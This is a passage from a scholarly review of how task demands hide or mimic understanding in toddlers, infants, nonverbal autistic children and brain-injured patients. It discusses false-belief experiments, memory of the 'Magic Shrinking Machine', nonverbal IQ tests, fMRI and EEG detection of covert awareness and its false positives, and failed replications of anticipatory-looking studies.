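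In *Reply to Rubio-Fernández et al*, Scott, Setoh and Baillargeon (2017) say they never expected practice to help while the urge to point to the real location was still strong. Three-year-olds in an earlier experiment had scored below chance on the standard task even after several "where" questions. Their position is coherent, and it applies to the invented example when the marble is still in the other container. A high score in Experiment 4 would have been hard to reconcile with it. But the critics are right that the account is flexible. Setoh and colleagues inferred from the scores which demands were too heavy, without measuring any toddler's self-control or mental capacity. An account with two adjustable limits can fit many patterns of scores.

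A more damaging objection is that toddlers may have passed Experiment 1 without thinking about Emma's belief. Rubio-Fernández and colleagues suggest that the practice questions, which were about where things are, may have prompted toddlers to point to the last place they knew the apple to be. In the standard task, that is the apple's real location, which is the wrong answer. After Ethan takes the apple away, it is also where Emma thinks the apple is, which is the right answer. Removing the apple therefore makes toddlers less tempted to point to its real location, but it also removes much of the conflict between belief and fact that made the story a test of belief.

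Scott, Setoh and Baillargeon reply that toddlers would have no reason to use this rule after practice with two pictures but not after practice with one. This argument applies only to the younger toddlers, since the older ones passed after either kind of practice. And the younger ones may have needed practice choosing between pictures before they could act on any idea of the answer, including a simple rule about the last place.

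*An associationist bias explains different processing demands for toddlers* (Fenici and Garofoli, 2020) proposes an even simpler explanation, that toddlers pick the container they associate most strongly with Emma and the apple. *Reply to Fenici and Garofoli* (Setoh and colleagues, 2020) objects that people should fall back on such shortcuts when a task is demanding, whereas these toddlers succeeded only when it became easier. The objection is fair for shortcuts in general, but a toddler who can't cope with the question may be unable to use an association either.

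The result has held up. In *2.5-year-olds succeed in identity and location elicited-response false-belief tasks*, Scott, Roby and Setoh tested 96 toddlers and varied the wording of the practice questions. When the practice and test questions used the same question word, either "where" or "which", 36 of 48 toddlers chose correctly, compared with 26 of 48 when the words differed. The difference is statistically reliable and suggests that the toddlers needed help with the particular kind of question, not just with being questioned.

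A laboratory in Munich also repeated the original Emma task with 58 German children aged 33 months, and 74% were right. The same children took another test of false-belief understanding, which had previously shown competence in some children under three. On that test, only 5% showed full competence and 15% partial competence. Either most of the toddlers understood false beliefs and the second test failed to show it, or many of them passed the Emma task without that understanding.

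### The case for a change at about four

Opponents of the processing-demands account think children acquire a new understanding of belief at about four. Perner and Roessler, for instance, argue that predicting Sally's search requires a deliberate switch to her perspective, which younger children cannot yet make. Some opponents think toddlers pass easier tests by following simple cues or rules about behaviour. Others think toddlers have a limited system that tracks "registrations", meaning where someone last encountered an object. Tracking registrations is enough to predict that Emma will go back to the container where she left her apple. But a registration does not capture how Emma thinks of the object, so a toddler who relies on registrations should fail when someone is mistaken about what an object is.

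Scott, Roby and Setoh designed a story to test this. Ava puts a ball in a box and leaves. Lily finds the ball and discovers that it opens out into a toy bunny. Ava returns in time to see Lily leave with the bunny, but Ava doesn't know it is her ball. With matching practice questions, 17 of 24 toddlers said Ava would look in the box, compared with 19 of 24 who answered the apple story correctly. This is evidence against the registration theory, but it does not answer the objection about last places, because the box is also the last place the toddlers knew the ball was before it turned into a bunny.

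The broadest evidence for a change at about age four is still the meta-analysis by Wellman, Cross and Watson, in which the age trend remained even in less demanding versions of the false-belief task. But it could only include versions that experimenters had already tried. If a task's demands all draw on the same limited capacity, reducing two of them together may have an effect that neither reduction has alone, and adding up their separate effects would underestimate the result.

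Averages in a meta-analysis also hide a lot of variation. *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl* notes that a fair number of the groups aged between three years three months and four years scored 80% or more on standard tasks, so it is risky to compare a new, easier test with an old average. In one such test, children act out the rest of the story with toy figures instead of answering a question. About 80% of children aged three years and seven months appeared to pass it, but the researchers had compared them with a different, slightly younger group who took the standard test. *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl* found no difference when it compared the two versions directly.

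Evidence about self-control is hard to interpret too. Children with better inhibitory control tend to do better on false-belief tasks. They may need that control to acquire an understanding of false beliefs, or only to show one they already have. Young bilingual children and Chinese preschoolers tend to have better inhibitory control than other children their age, yet very young children in both groups don't score above chance on the standard task. This counts against the idea that poor self-control is the only obstacle. Setoh and colleagues reply that the task's other demands remain. They cite a large study of Chinese preschoolers in which working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, predicted scores and inhibitory control did not.

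Following the same children as they grow up is a better test. A toddler who passes the Emma task by understanding belief should have an advantage on later tests of belief, even ones that look quite different. Sodian, Kaltefleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Continuity in false belief understanding from 33 to 52 months of age*, tested 75 children twice, 19 months apart. At 33 months, 72% passed a version of the Emma task.

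At 52 months, the children saw that a tube of Smarties sweets contained a toy pig, and had to say what someone who had never looked inside would think it held. Those who had passed the Emma task were more likely to answer correctly, even after the researchers controlled for language ability and inhibitory control. The correlation was modest, at 0.28, but a rule about last places can't explain it, because the Smarties test doesn't involve a search.

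The same children also heard that Paul's mittens were in his backpack but that he thought they were in the closet, and had to predict where he would look. The earlier result did not reliably predict success on this test, although inhibitory control did. This fits poorly with the processing-demands account, because the search for the mittens resembles Emma's search more than the Smarties test does. Sodian and colleagues suggest that toddlers have a core understanding of how seeing, believing and acting are related, and that children strengthen and extend it over the next two years. Of the original 142 children, 67 dropped out before the second round, mainly because of the pandemic, so the estimates are less certain than the researchers had planned.

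### Making an easier test harder

If demands can hide an understanding of belief, adding demands to a test that young children usually pass should make them fail. Schneider and colleagues found a similar effect in adults in 2012. They showed films in which a person wrongly believed that a ball was in one of two boxes. Adults who only had to watch for a wave looked towards the box where the person expected the ball to be, but adults who also had to attend to a stream of spoken letters did not. Adults understand false beliefs, so the extra work must have affected their performance, not their competence.

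Where the object ends up also affects the results of looking tests. *Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?* describes an experiment by Wang and Leslie with three-year-olds and adults. Both groups looked toward the place where a mistaken person would search if the object had left the scene, but showed no preference if it had moved to the other box.

Scott and Roby (2015), in *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task*, made the story harder to follow. They read a picture book to 56 children of about three and measured where they looked, since people tend to look longer at a picture that matches what they hear. In the story, Mia puts a cookie for her grandmother in a bag and goes to get her shoes. While she is away, Danny moves the cookie to a box. Mia's mother tells her to hurry, and Mia runs in to get the cookie. The children then saw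 two pictures of someone in a hooded coat from behind, carrying the bag in one and the box in the other, and heard that Mia was taking the present to Grandma's.

Half the children heard one more sentence before the pictures appeared: "She grabs the cookie and runs out the door." This suggests that Mia took the bag without checking inside. These children looked at the person with the bag for 2.2 seconds on average and at the person with the box for 1.6. The other children didn't hear the sentence, so for them Mia might have looked around and found the cookie in the box. They divided their time almost equally, at 2.3 and 2.2 seconds.

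Among the children who heard the ambiguous story, those with better language skills, as reported by their parents, looked more at the person with the bag (a correlation of 0.48). The quarter with the best language skills looked at the bag for 3.1 seconds and the box for 1.6, and these times were almost exactly reversed for the quarter with the weakest. These figures are rough because each quarter had only seven children. Language skill made no reliable difference among the children who heard the extra sentence.

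These results are a problem for some of the simpler explanations of early success. A rule that people look for things where they last saw them applies equally to both stories, so it doesn't explain why one sentence made such a difference. The theory of an early system that tracks registrations doesn't predict a link with language either, because its supporters hold that the system works independently of it. Scott and Roby acknowledge that the system may be less independent than its supporters think, or that six seconds of looking may have given slower, more deliberate reasoning time to take over.

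It is less clear that the ambiguous story overloaded the children. A child could plausibly decide that Mia looked around and found the cookie, in which case she no longer has a false belief when she leaves. That child should look at the person with the box, however much mental capacity they have to spare. Scott and Roby think the story better fits the reading in which Mia still has a false belief, and children with stronger language may have been better at noticing this. The extra sentence also gave children a few more seconds to think before the pictures appeared. So the children who looked at the box may have run out of capacity or understood the story differently, and we can't tell which from their looking times.

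## Knowledge that cannot be put into words

To answer a question, a child has to turn what they know into speech, or at least into a deliberate choice, and some knowledge is hard to use this way. Most people who can tie a shoelace would struggle to describe the movements, so a written exam would greatly underestimate their skill. When psychologists let children act, pick out photographs or use their hands instead of explaining, they often find knowledge that is missing from what the children say. The psychologists then have to work out whether both tests measure the same knowledge, because a child who succeeds by acting may be relying on something simpler.

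### The Magic Shrinking Machine

Most adults' earliest memories date from the age of about three or four. One possible reason is that children who can't yet describe an event store it in a form that they can't later put into words. Simcock and Hayne (2002), in *Breaking the Barrier?*, tested this idea with a game that no child could have seen elsewhere. They brought a "Magic Shrinking Machine" to the homes of about 80 children aged 27, 33 or 39 months. The child pulled a lever to light up the machine, took a toy from a case, put it inside and turned a handle that made strange sounds. A small door then opened to reveal a smaller copy of the toy. The child did this with seven toys and played the game again the next day, by which time children of all three ages could work the machine alone.

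The experimenters returned to about half of the children after six months and to the rest after a year. They left the machine outside at first so that the children could not just describe what was in front of them. They asked each child to tell them everything about the game, then asked direct questions, such as what the toys were, and then showed a photograph of the machine in case it prompted more. Next they gave a recognition test, in which the child had to pick out each of ten objects from the game from a set of four similar photographs, such as the right teddy bear from four bears. Finally, they brought in the machine and asked the child to make it work.

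On average, the children reported 21% of the 23 things they could have mentioned. They recognised 54% of the photographs and reproduced 64% of the five actions.

These percentages exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a child who guesses among four photographs will be right a quarter of the time, but won't say "we turned the handle" by luck. If the children recognised some photographs and guessed the rest, a score of 54% means they recognised about 39%, which is still nearly twice what they reported. The re-enactment score is harder to correct, because children could guess that a lever should be pulled or a handle turned, and the experiment had no comparison group of children seeing the machine for the first time.

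More surprisingly, no child described the game with a word they could not say when they played it. Parents had marked which of 23 words, such as "ball" and "turn", their child could say at the time of the game, and they did so again at the time of the test. By then children of all ages had learned most of the words, but their verbal reports were still what Simcock and Hayne describe as "frozen in time". The same children recognised 36 photographs and performed 20 actions for which they had lacked the word at the time of the game.

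A count of zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the children often failed to mention things even when they had known the words all along. Many of those 56 items would have gone unmentioned anyway, and a child is probably slower to use a word learned last month than one learned a year ago. The result also depends on the parents' lists. If a parent wrongly marked a word as known at the time of the game, the child could have learned it later and used it in the interview without the researchers noticing. Still, if children could easily apply new words to old memories, about 80 of them should have produced at least a few examples.

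Morris and Baker-Ward (2007), in *Fragile But Real*, did find examples. They taught two-year-olds who had no colour words to start a bubble machine by choosing a bubble solution of a particular colour. Over the next two months the children learned colour words in weekly activities. When the researchers then asked about the machine, a significant proportion of the children used their new words to report what had happened.

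Morris and Baker-Ward kept physical reminders of the event in view when they prompted the children, which Simcock and Hayne had deliberately avoided. A child who sees a familiar object may recognise it and then name it, and naming it requires no memory of the event. But recognising the right colour does require memory, and the child could not have named that colour when the memory formed. The two experiments are therefore compatible. Children seem able to put an early memory into words they learned later if they can see something that reminds them of it, but they rarely do so when they are only asked a question.

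Children can sometimes describe early events years later. *Magic memories* (Jack, Simcock and Hayne, 2012) followed 46 children who took part in a unique event when they were 27 to 51 months old and talked about it with an interviewer the next day. Six years later, nine of them could recall it verbally, including two who had been under three at the time. This is strong evidence that a child under three can form a memory and describe it much later. It bears less directly on whether memories formed without words can later be put into words, because these children could already talk and had discussed the event the next day, so their memories may have been partly verbal from the start.

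### Right door, wrong answer

In the shrinking-machine experiment, the children talked about one part of the game and acted out another. A more direct comparison is between a child's answer to a question and an action that draws on the same knowledge. Rhodes and Brandone made this comparison with a false-belief task in *Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words* (2014).

The child sat facing a red door and a blue door, each with a box of the same colour beside it. An experimenter played with the child, put a toy caterpillar in the red box and left the room, saying she would ring a bell when she wanted to come back. In practice rounds the child had learned that she returned through the door next to the box where she had left the toy. While she was away, a second experimenter suggested a trick, and together they moved the caterpillar to the blue box. The second experimenter asked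 where the first one thought the caterpillar was. Then the bell rang, and the child had to open a door for her. A child who takes the first experimenter's mistaken belief into account should choose the red box and then open the red door.

Of the 26 three-year-olds who took this version, nine got both the question and the door right, and eight got both wrong. Seven answered the question wrongly but then opened the right door, and two did the reverse. Over two trials, only one of which included the question, the children chose the right door 68% of the time, which is reliably better than chance.

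Another 21 children took a true-belief version, in which the first experimenter saw the move. These children scored just over 70% on both the question and the door. They evidently understood "think" in the question when the belief was true. They also weren't just opening the door nearest to where the experimenter had gone out, because that door was wrong in this version.

Rhodes and Brandone conclude that three-year-olds have an implicit understanding of belief, which can guide their actions, before they have an explicit one that they can use to answer questions. But the evidence for a difference within individual children is weak. Only nine children did better on one measure than on the other, and they split seven to two. If the two measures were equally hard, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The individual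 results imply that 42% of the children answered the question correctly, but the statistical analysis gives 30%, which would make the gap between the measures larger.

A lack of words doesn't explain why these children failed the question, since they could answer by pointing at a box. The question required them to consider someone's thoughts, whereas the bell only required them to go to a door. Rhodes and Brandone suggest asking children which door the experimenter will come through, which would keep a spoken question without asking about anyone's thoughts. The door choice also has a simpler explanation than knowing the answer, since a child who only tracks registrations would open the right door in both versions.

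### What children show with their hands

Children sometimes give one explanation in words and a different one in gestures at the same time. In 1986 Church and Goldin-Meadow studied the gestures of children explaining their answers to Piaget's conservation tasks. *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others* (Kim, Paulus and colleagues, 2016) reports that children in such tasks tend to talk only about the height of the water in a glass, while their hands also indicate its width. A child might say that the tall glass has more "because it's taller" while holding two hands close together to show how narrow it is.

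Church and Goldin-Meadow called this a mismatch between gesture and speech, and took it as a sign that a child's understanding was in transition. The gesture expresses a correct idea that a transcript of the child's words would leave out. But to pass the task by reasoning about dimensions, a child must also see that the narrower glass makes up for the higher water, and hands held close together don't show that the child understands this.

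Kim and colleagues used both gestures and choices to find out whether children know when they don't know something. They tested 36 German children, half aged three and half aged four. An experimenter hid a toy in a box under three conditions. In the first, the child saw which toy went in. In the second, the child saw two toys and heard that one of them would go in, but not which one. In the third, the child saw no toy beforehand.

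An adult called Max then wanted to know what was in the box, and the child could either tell him or leave it to the experimenter. The children agreed to tell him on 63% of trials when they had seen the toy, 47% when they had seen two possible toys and 33% when they had seen none. Later the experimenter repeated the three conditions without Max and asked, "Do you know what's inside the box or do you not know?" The children's answers were fairly accurate when they had seen the toy or none, but they often claimed to know when they had seen two.

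The four-year-olds also shrugged, looked away, or tilted or shook their heads more often when they had seen two toys or none than when they had seen the one that went in. The three-year-olds' gestures did not differ reliably between the conditions, so the gestures are evidence only about the older group.

The scoring made the task with Max easier in one respect, because refusing to tell Max counted as correct whenever the child could not know what was in the box. A shy child who never told him anything would have scored full marks in two of the three conditions. Shyness alone can't explain why children refused more often the less information they had, but it may have widened the gap between the two tasks.

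Kim and colleagues offer several other explanations for that gap. To help Max, a child has to name a particular toy, which makes the uncertainty hard to miss, but a child can say "I know" without naming anything. A child who has seen a ball and a car may also say "I know" and mean only that the answer is one of those two, which is true. Children may also take more care when somebody is relying on them. On any of these explanations, the children noticed that they were missing information, but their verbal answers were wrong because they used the word "know" more loosely than the experimenter did, or because the question gave them no reason to check.

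### Intelligence tests for children who speak little

Some children have this difficulty with almost every question an examiner might ask. The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, one of the most widely used intelligence tests, relies heavily on spoken communication. An autistic child who speaks little or not at all may be unable to complete it, and teachers may conclude that the child has a severe intellectual disability.

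Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices require much less language. In each item, the child chooses one of several pieces to fill a gap in a pattern, and the examiner can explain the task just by pointing to the gap. *Standard tests underestimate nonverbal children with autism* (Kremen, 2015) reports a pilot study in which Isabelle Soulières, a psychologist at the University of Quebec in Montreal, and her team tested 30 autistic children with little or no speech. None of them could complete the Wechsler test. On Raven's matrices, 65% scored in the normal range and 10% reached the 90th percentile. Because 65% of 30 is not a whole number, the percentages presumably describe a smaller group who finished the puzzles.

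The children also looked for shapes hidden in pictures and for a symbol among many similar ones. Those who did well on one of the three tests tended to do well on the others, which would not happen if they were placing pieces at random. For the children who scored in the normal range, not finishing a Wechsler test did not mean that they could not reason.

It is less clear how much else their scores show. All three tests measure how well a child handles visual patterns, while the Wechsler scale also covers other abilities, including verbal ones. A normal score on Raven's matrices does not mean that the child would have scored normally on the Wechsler scale if it had not required speech. The two tests may measure partly different abilities, as with the market children's arithmetic. A school could still use the result, since a child who can complete difficult patterns is probably ready for harder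 work than a teacher would set after seeing only the failed test.

Nonverbal tests have task demands of their own. In *Analyzing the Impact of Four Cognitive Constructs on NVIQ Test Performance*, Lancaster, Smolak and colleagues examined seven nonverbal intelligence tests, including Raven's, for their demands on attention, understanding of language, working memory and the ability to pick up regularities. They argue that no such test is free of them. A child must understand language to follow spoken instructions, even when the answers are nonverbal, and some puzzles are easier for children who name the pictures to themselves. Four of the seven tests end after several wrong answers in a row, so a child whose attention drifts for a minute may never reach items they could have solved. Lancaster and colleagues rated the tests' content and did not measure how much each demand lowers children's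 scores. They focused mainly on children with language disorders and attention deficits, but an autistic child can be at the same disadvantage.

The wish to find hidden ability can also lead people to see ability that isn't there. Kremen also describes a 12-year-old girl who began to type thoughtful sentences after learning the Rapid Prompting Method, in which an adult teaches a child to point to letters and eventually to type. The article's publisher added a note that it did not endorse the method. An adult who prompts a child can influence the answer without meaning to, so sentences produced this way are weak evidence of what the child knows unless someone checks that the adult could not have supplied them. In Raven's test, by contrast, the examiner points only to the gap, and the child chooses the piece.

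### Asking a patient to imagine tennis

Doctors usually test whether people with severe brain injuries are aware by asking them to do something, such as move a hand. Patients in a vegetative state have periods of wakefulness but show no sign of awareness in these tests. Minimally conscious patients show some signs, but not consistently. A patient who understands every word but cannot control any muscle would fail just as one who understands nothing would.

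In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues found a way for a patient to respond without moving. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes the patient as a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after a head injury. The researchers scanned her brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that they repeatedly asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds and then to relax. In other rounds they asked her to imagine walking through her house. Each request produced activity in the brain areas that healthy volunteers use for the same task, and the activity stopped when they told her to relax. The researchers concluded that she understood the requests and was choosing to carry them out.

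*Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage* raises the objection that her brain may have reacted automatically to what she heard. The word "tennis" might trigger movement-related brain activity in someone who is not aware of hearing it. However, her brain activity lasted for half a minute and ended on request, which counts against this. A later study of 54 patients provides better evidence. Five of them passed the imagery test, and one used the two kinds of imagery to answer yes-or-no questions about their own life (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025, *Consensus on covert awareness*). That patient's brain activity depended on the right answer to each question, which an automatic reaction to the word "tennis" could not explain.

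Researchers call this condition covert awareness or cognitive motor dissociation. The largest study of how common it is, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), included 353 adults at six centres in several countries. Staff first tested each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. Within a week, the patient was given commands such as "imagine playing tennis" or "open and close your hand" during fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp) or both. A patient counted as responding if either method detected a response.

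| | No response to commands at the bedside | Response to commands at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 60 of 241 (25%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |
| Tested with fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| Tested with EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Tested with both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |

One in four of the patients who seemed unable to follow commands showed a brain response to the commands. Among the 140 patients whom the bedside test classed as comatose or vegetative, 28 (20%) showed such a response. Earlier analyses that pooled smaller studies had estimated the rate for vegetative patients at 14 to 17%.

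These rates do not necessarily hold for all such patients. The centres did not draw a random sample, and many of the patients had survived for months and had families who could bring them to a specialist hospital. The rate also ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, partly because the centres used different tasks and analyses. Patients who took both tests were far more likely to respond than those who took one. A second test gives a patient another chance to show awareness, especially if alertness comes and goes, but it also raises the chance of a false positive. The two methods agreed barely more than chance would produce, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

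### Patients who answer but show nothing in the scanner

The right-hand column of the table contains the clearest false negatives. All 112 patients in it had followed commands or spoken intelligibly at the bedside, yet 69 showed no response on fMRI or EEG. These 69 included 18 of the 35 patients who had recovered enough to use everyday objects properly or answer simple yes-or-no questions correctly. Bodien and colleagues do not count separately the patients who could answer aloud, but smaller studies describe similar cases. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* mentions three patients who had shown at the bedside that they could use language, but whose fMRI scans showed none of the activity seen in healthy people. In *Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following*, imagining playing tennis produced a detectable response in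 nine of ten healthy people but in none of the three patients who could follow commands at the bedside.

The scanner test doesn't require movement, but it is more demanding in other ways than a bedside test. To squeeze a doctor's hand, a patient has to understand one request and act once. The imagery test requires the patient to remember the instruction, keep up a mental picture for half a minute, stop, and start again, for several minutes in all. Bodien and colleagues think these demands are a likely reason for the low response rate, though nobody has proved it. They add that the centres set strict criteria to avoid false positives, which makes false negatives more common. Even in healthy volunteers, the centres' methods had detected a response in 70 to 100% of people, depending on the study. A scan that shows no response is therefore poor evidence that a patient is unaware. Bedside examination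 misses patients who understand but can't move, so neither test can replace the other.

### Brain responses when nobody gave a command

False positives matter too, because families and doctors may rely on a scan when they decide whether to continue life support. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms* (Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often EEG produces them. The researchers took recordings from patients who had received no commands, added markers for imaginary commands, and ran ten published methods for detecting a response. Because there were no real commands, any response a method detected was a false positive.

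Seven of the methods detected a response in no more than 7% of patients. The other three detected one in 14%, 22% and 23% of up to 850 patients, and the rates were similar in a new set of recordings. When the researchers applied these three methods to patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, they found responses in 12 to 27%. Repeating a test increased the share of patients with a false response. With one method, 14% had a false response after one run, and 63% had at least one after seven.

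Gorenshtein and colleagues traced one of the high false-positive rates to a statistical error. A 2011 method by Goldfine and colleagues compares the brain's rhythms after a command with its rhythms at rest. When testing whether the difference is larger than chance, it treats several measurements from the same command as independent. Measurements taken moments apart resemble each other, so the method underestimates how much the rhythms vary by themselves, and an ordinary fluctuation can look like a response. When Gorenshtein and colleagues counted each command as a single unit, the false-positive rate in new patients fell from 23% to under 1%. The corrected method still detected a response in 93% of sessions in which stroke patients really were alternating between imagery and rest. But it could rarely distinguish imagined movements of the left hand from those of the right, so it can show that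 a patient is responding to the command but not that the patient is imagining what was asked.

These rates describe the researchers' own reconstructions of the methods, some of which required guesses about details that the original publications left out. When they wrote a second version of one method from the same publication, it found responses in 96% of recordings, compared with 27% for their first version. The results therefore can't reveal how many of Bodien's 60 patients were false positives. They do show how much depends on the answer. Suppose that imaging detects 38% of the patients who can follow commands, whether or not they can move, and that a fraction *f* of those who can't follow commands also produce a response. If *c* is the share of unresponsive patients who can follow commands, then the 25% who responded are made up of

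0.25 = 0.38*c* + *f*(1 − *c*)

With no false positives, *c* would be about 66%, so most patients who seemed unresponsive would understand what people were asking of them. With a false-positive rate of 5%, *c* would be 61%, and with a rate of 20% it would be 28%.

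## Tests that ask no question

Infants and animals can't follow an instruction to imagine tennis, so researchers have to infer what they understand from behaviour nobody requested, such as where an infant looks, which person a chimpanzee begs from, or what an animal does in front of a mirror. These tests don't require language, but the researcher has to decide what a look or a gesture means.

### Looking longer at an impossible event

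To test whether infants know that an object still exists when they can't see it, Piaget hid a toy and watched whether they searched for it. Infants under about eight months will grab a toy in plain view, but if someone covers it with a cloth, they usually don't lift the cloth. Between about eight and twelve months they do search, but often in the wrong place. After finding a toy several times under cloth A, they watch the experimenter hide it under cloth B and then reach for A again, a mistake known as the A-not-B error. Piaget concluded that young infants don't think of an object as existing apart from their own looking and reaching.

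But an infant who knows the toy is there can still fail to find it. The infant has to remember the toy, remove the cloth before grasping it and, in the A-not-B task, suppress a reach that has just worked. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman avoided these demands with a method called violation of expectation. Infants of about five months watched a screen swing back and forth through half a circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. An experimenter then put a box in the screen's path. In one event the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the other, the experimenters secretly removed the box once it was hidden, and the screen swung through the full half circle as if nothing had been there. The infants looked longer at this seemingly impossible event, even though they had already grown bored with that movement. They showed no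 such preference when no box was in the way.

Psychologists still rely on this method, which assumes that infants look longer at what they don't expect. HealthDay's *Hop To! Your Crying Baby Expects You To Comfort Them, Study Shows* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 75 infants. At 6, 9 and 12 months, they looked longer at a video of a woman ignoring a crying baby than at one of her going to comfort it. The researchers inferred that infants expect comfort. The effect was weaker in infants whose mothers reported more symptoms of depression. These infants may expect less comfort, or they may behave differently in a laboratory.

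The method also works only if the two events don't differ in any other way that might hold an infant's attention. But in the drawbridge events, the full swing involves more movement. In 1999 Rivera, Wakeley and Langer reported that infants looked longer at the full swing whether or not it was possible. The original control condition counts against this explanation, but the two laboratories' results are hard to reconcile.

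The difficulty of removing a cloth doesn't fully explain why infants fail to search for hidden objects. In 1997 Yuko Munakata and colleagues taught seven-month-olds a simple action that brought a distant toy within reach. The infants used it more reliably when the screen in front of the toy was transparent than when it was opaque, although the action was the same. Munakata proposed that an infant's memory of a hidden object can be strong enough to affect looking but too weak to guide a reach.

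Much older children show a similar gap. Infants only a few months old look longer when a ball seems to have passed through a solid wall. Two-year-olds can open a door to get a ball, but when the ball rolls behind a screen with several doors, they choose a door more or less at random, even though a wall sticking up above the screen shows where the ball must have stopped. Noticing that something odd has happened probably takes less knowledge than working out in advance where the ball will be, so an infant's long look shouldn't count as the knowledge Piaget was testing.

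### From hidden objects to hidden beliefs

In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Baillargeon used the same method to test whether 15-month-olds understand false beliefs. *Testing the stability of theory of mind* (Poulin-Dubois, Azar and colleagues, 2020) describes a close copy of the procedure. A woman puts a toy in one of two boxes and later reaches into that box twice more. While she is away, a magnet under the stage moves the toy to the other box. She returns and reaches into one of the boxes, and a researcher times how long the infant looks. An infant who understands her mistake should be surprised if she reaches into the box that now holds the toy. If the infant looks at that reach for 12 seconds and at a reach into the empty box for 8, the score is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6, where 0.5 means no preference.

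Onishi and Baillargeon's infants did look longer when the woman, who was mistaken about where the toy was, reached into the box that held it. When she had seen the toy move, they looked longer if she reached into the empty box, so they weren't just reacting to her use of a new box. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) explain such results by a principle of consistency, under which infants expect people to act in line with what they want and believe.

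Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman offered two simpler explanations in 2005. Infants may remember the woman, the toy and the box as a combination and look longer at a new one. Or they may have relied on the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Both explanations fit the infants' looking times whether or not the woman saw the toy move.

### Looking where someone will go

Anticipatory looking measures where a subject looks before an event, whereas violation of expectation measures the reaction afterwards. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, describe an early example by Clements and Perner from 1994. A mouse called Sam thinks his cheese is in box A, but the children know it is now in box B. Each box stands outside a different exit from Sam's home. When the children heard that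 Sam was coming for his cheese, most of the young three-year-olds looked at exit A, but when the experimenter asked where he would come out, they said B.

In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra tested 25-month-olds without the story or the question. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. The child watches films of a woman behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. A puppet bear puts a ball in one of the boxes while she watches. The windows light up, a sound plays, and a moment later she reaches through the window above the ball. The child sees this twice, with the ball on the left and then on the right. During the second film, researchers check whether the child looks at the correct window before the woman reaches. They exclude children who don't, because they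 can't learn what a child thinks she will do if the child isn't predicting her actions.

The third film tests belief and has two versions. In one, the woman sees the bear put the ball on the left and then move it to the right. She turns away, and the bear takes the ball out of the scene. She should think it is on the right, in its last position. In the other version, she turns away while the ball is still on the left and misses the move and the removal. She should think it is still on the left. A child who always looks at the ball's last position will pass the first version and fail the second, so researchers need children to pass both.

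Most of the 20 children in the original analysis looked first at the correct window. Interpreting this as an understanding of belief requires assuming that children predict a stranger's actions without being asked, and that they look where they expect the stranger to act.

### Repeating the belief experiments

Two of the original researchers, Southgate and Csibra, took part in the replication by Kampis and colleagues, which used nearly identical films with 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest. The researchers excluded children who hadn't paid attention or given usable data, which left 90. Only 49 (54%) looked at the correct window in the second film, when the woman knew where the ball was. Twenty-two of those 49 (45%) looked at the correct side in the false-belief film. Both figures are consistent with random looking.

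The first figure undermines the second. If children who weren't predicting anything looked left or right equally often, about as many chose the right window by luck as the 41 who chose the wrong one. That leaves around eight of the 49 who were really predicting. Even if all eight understood false beliefs, the group's expected score on the test would be only about 58%, which is too close to chance to detect reliably with 49 children. In the original experiment 20 of 31 children had passed the check, and random looking would produce a result at least that good about 7% of the time. Kampis and colleagues conclude that the 2007 finding should no longer count as evidence that two-year-olds understand false beliefs, and that their own result can't be evidence that two-year-olds lack this understanding.

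Schuwerk and Priewasser's team also failed to reproduce the finding in 78 children aged 25 months, although they reproduced it in 115 adults. Again, a surprising number of participants hadn't predicted the woman's action in the earlier films. In a first experiment with 48 children aged two and three, the team picked out the six who had looked correctly in all three check films. When the woman had a false belief about a toy that was no longer there, five of the six looked at the wrong window, the one above the toy's last position.

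Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues, in *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction*, found the same tendency in a much larger sample. They showed each child cartoons in which an animal followed a mouse through a Y-shaped tunnel with a box at each of its two exits. The sample included 185 children, with 173 tested at 27 months, 142 at 36 months and 71 at 52 months. Each child watched up to twelve false-belief cartoons, which should give a more reliable score than a single film. The score combines where the child looked first and where the child looked longer:

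| Age | Animal knows where the mouse is | Animal thinks it is in its last hiding place | Animal thinks it is in its first hiding place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 months | 71% | 60% | 42% |
| 36 months | 69% | 57% | 43% |
| 52 months | 70% | 55% | 45% |

These children did predict where the animal would go when it knew where the mouse was. In the false-belief cartoons, they scored reliably above chance in one version and reliably below it in the other, so their average was about 50%. A weak tendency to look at the mouse's last hiding place explains both results. If the 27-month-olds followed that tendency 20% of the time and otherwise looked at random, they would score 60% and 40%, close to their actual scores of 60% and 42%. The lower-scoring version also requires children to remember more, but forgetting alone would lower scores only to 50%.

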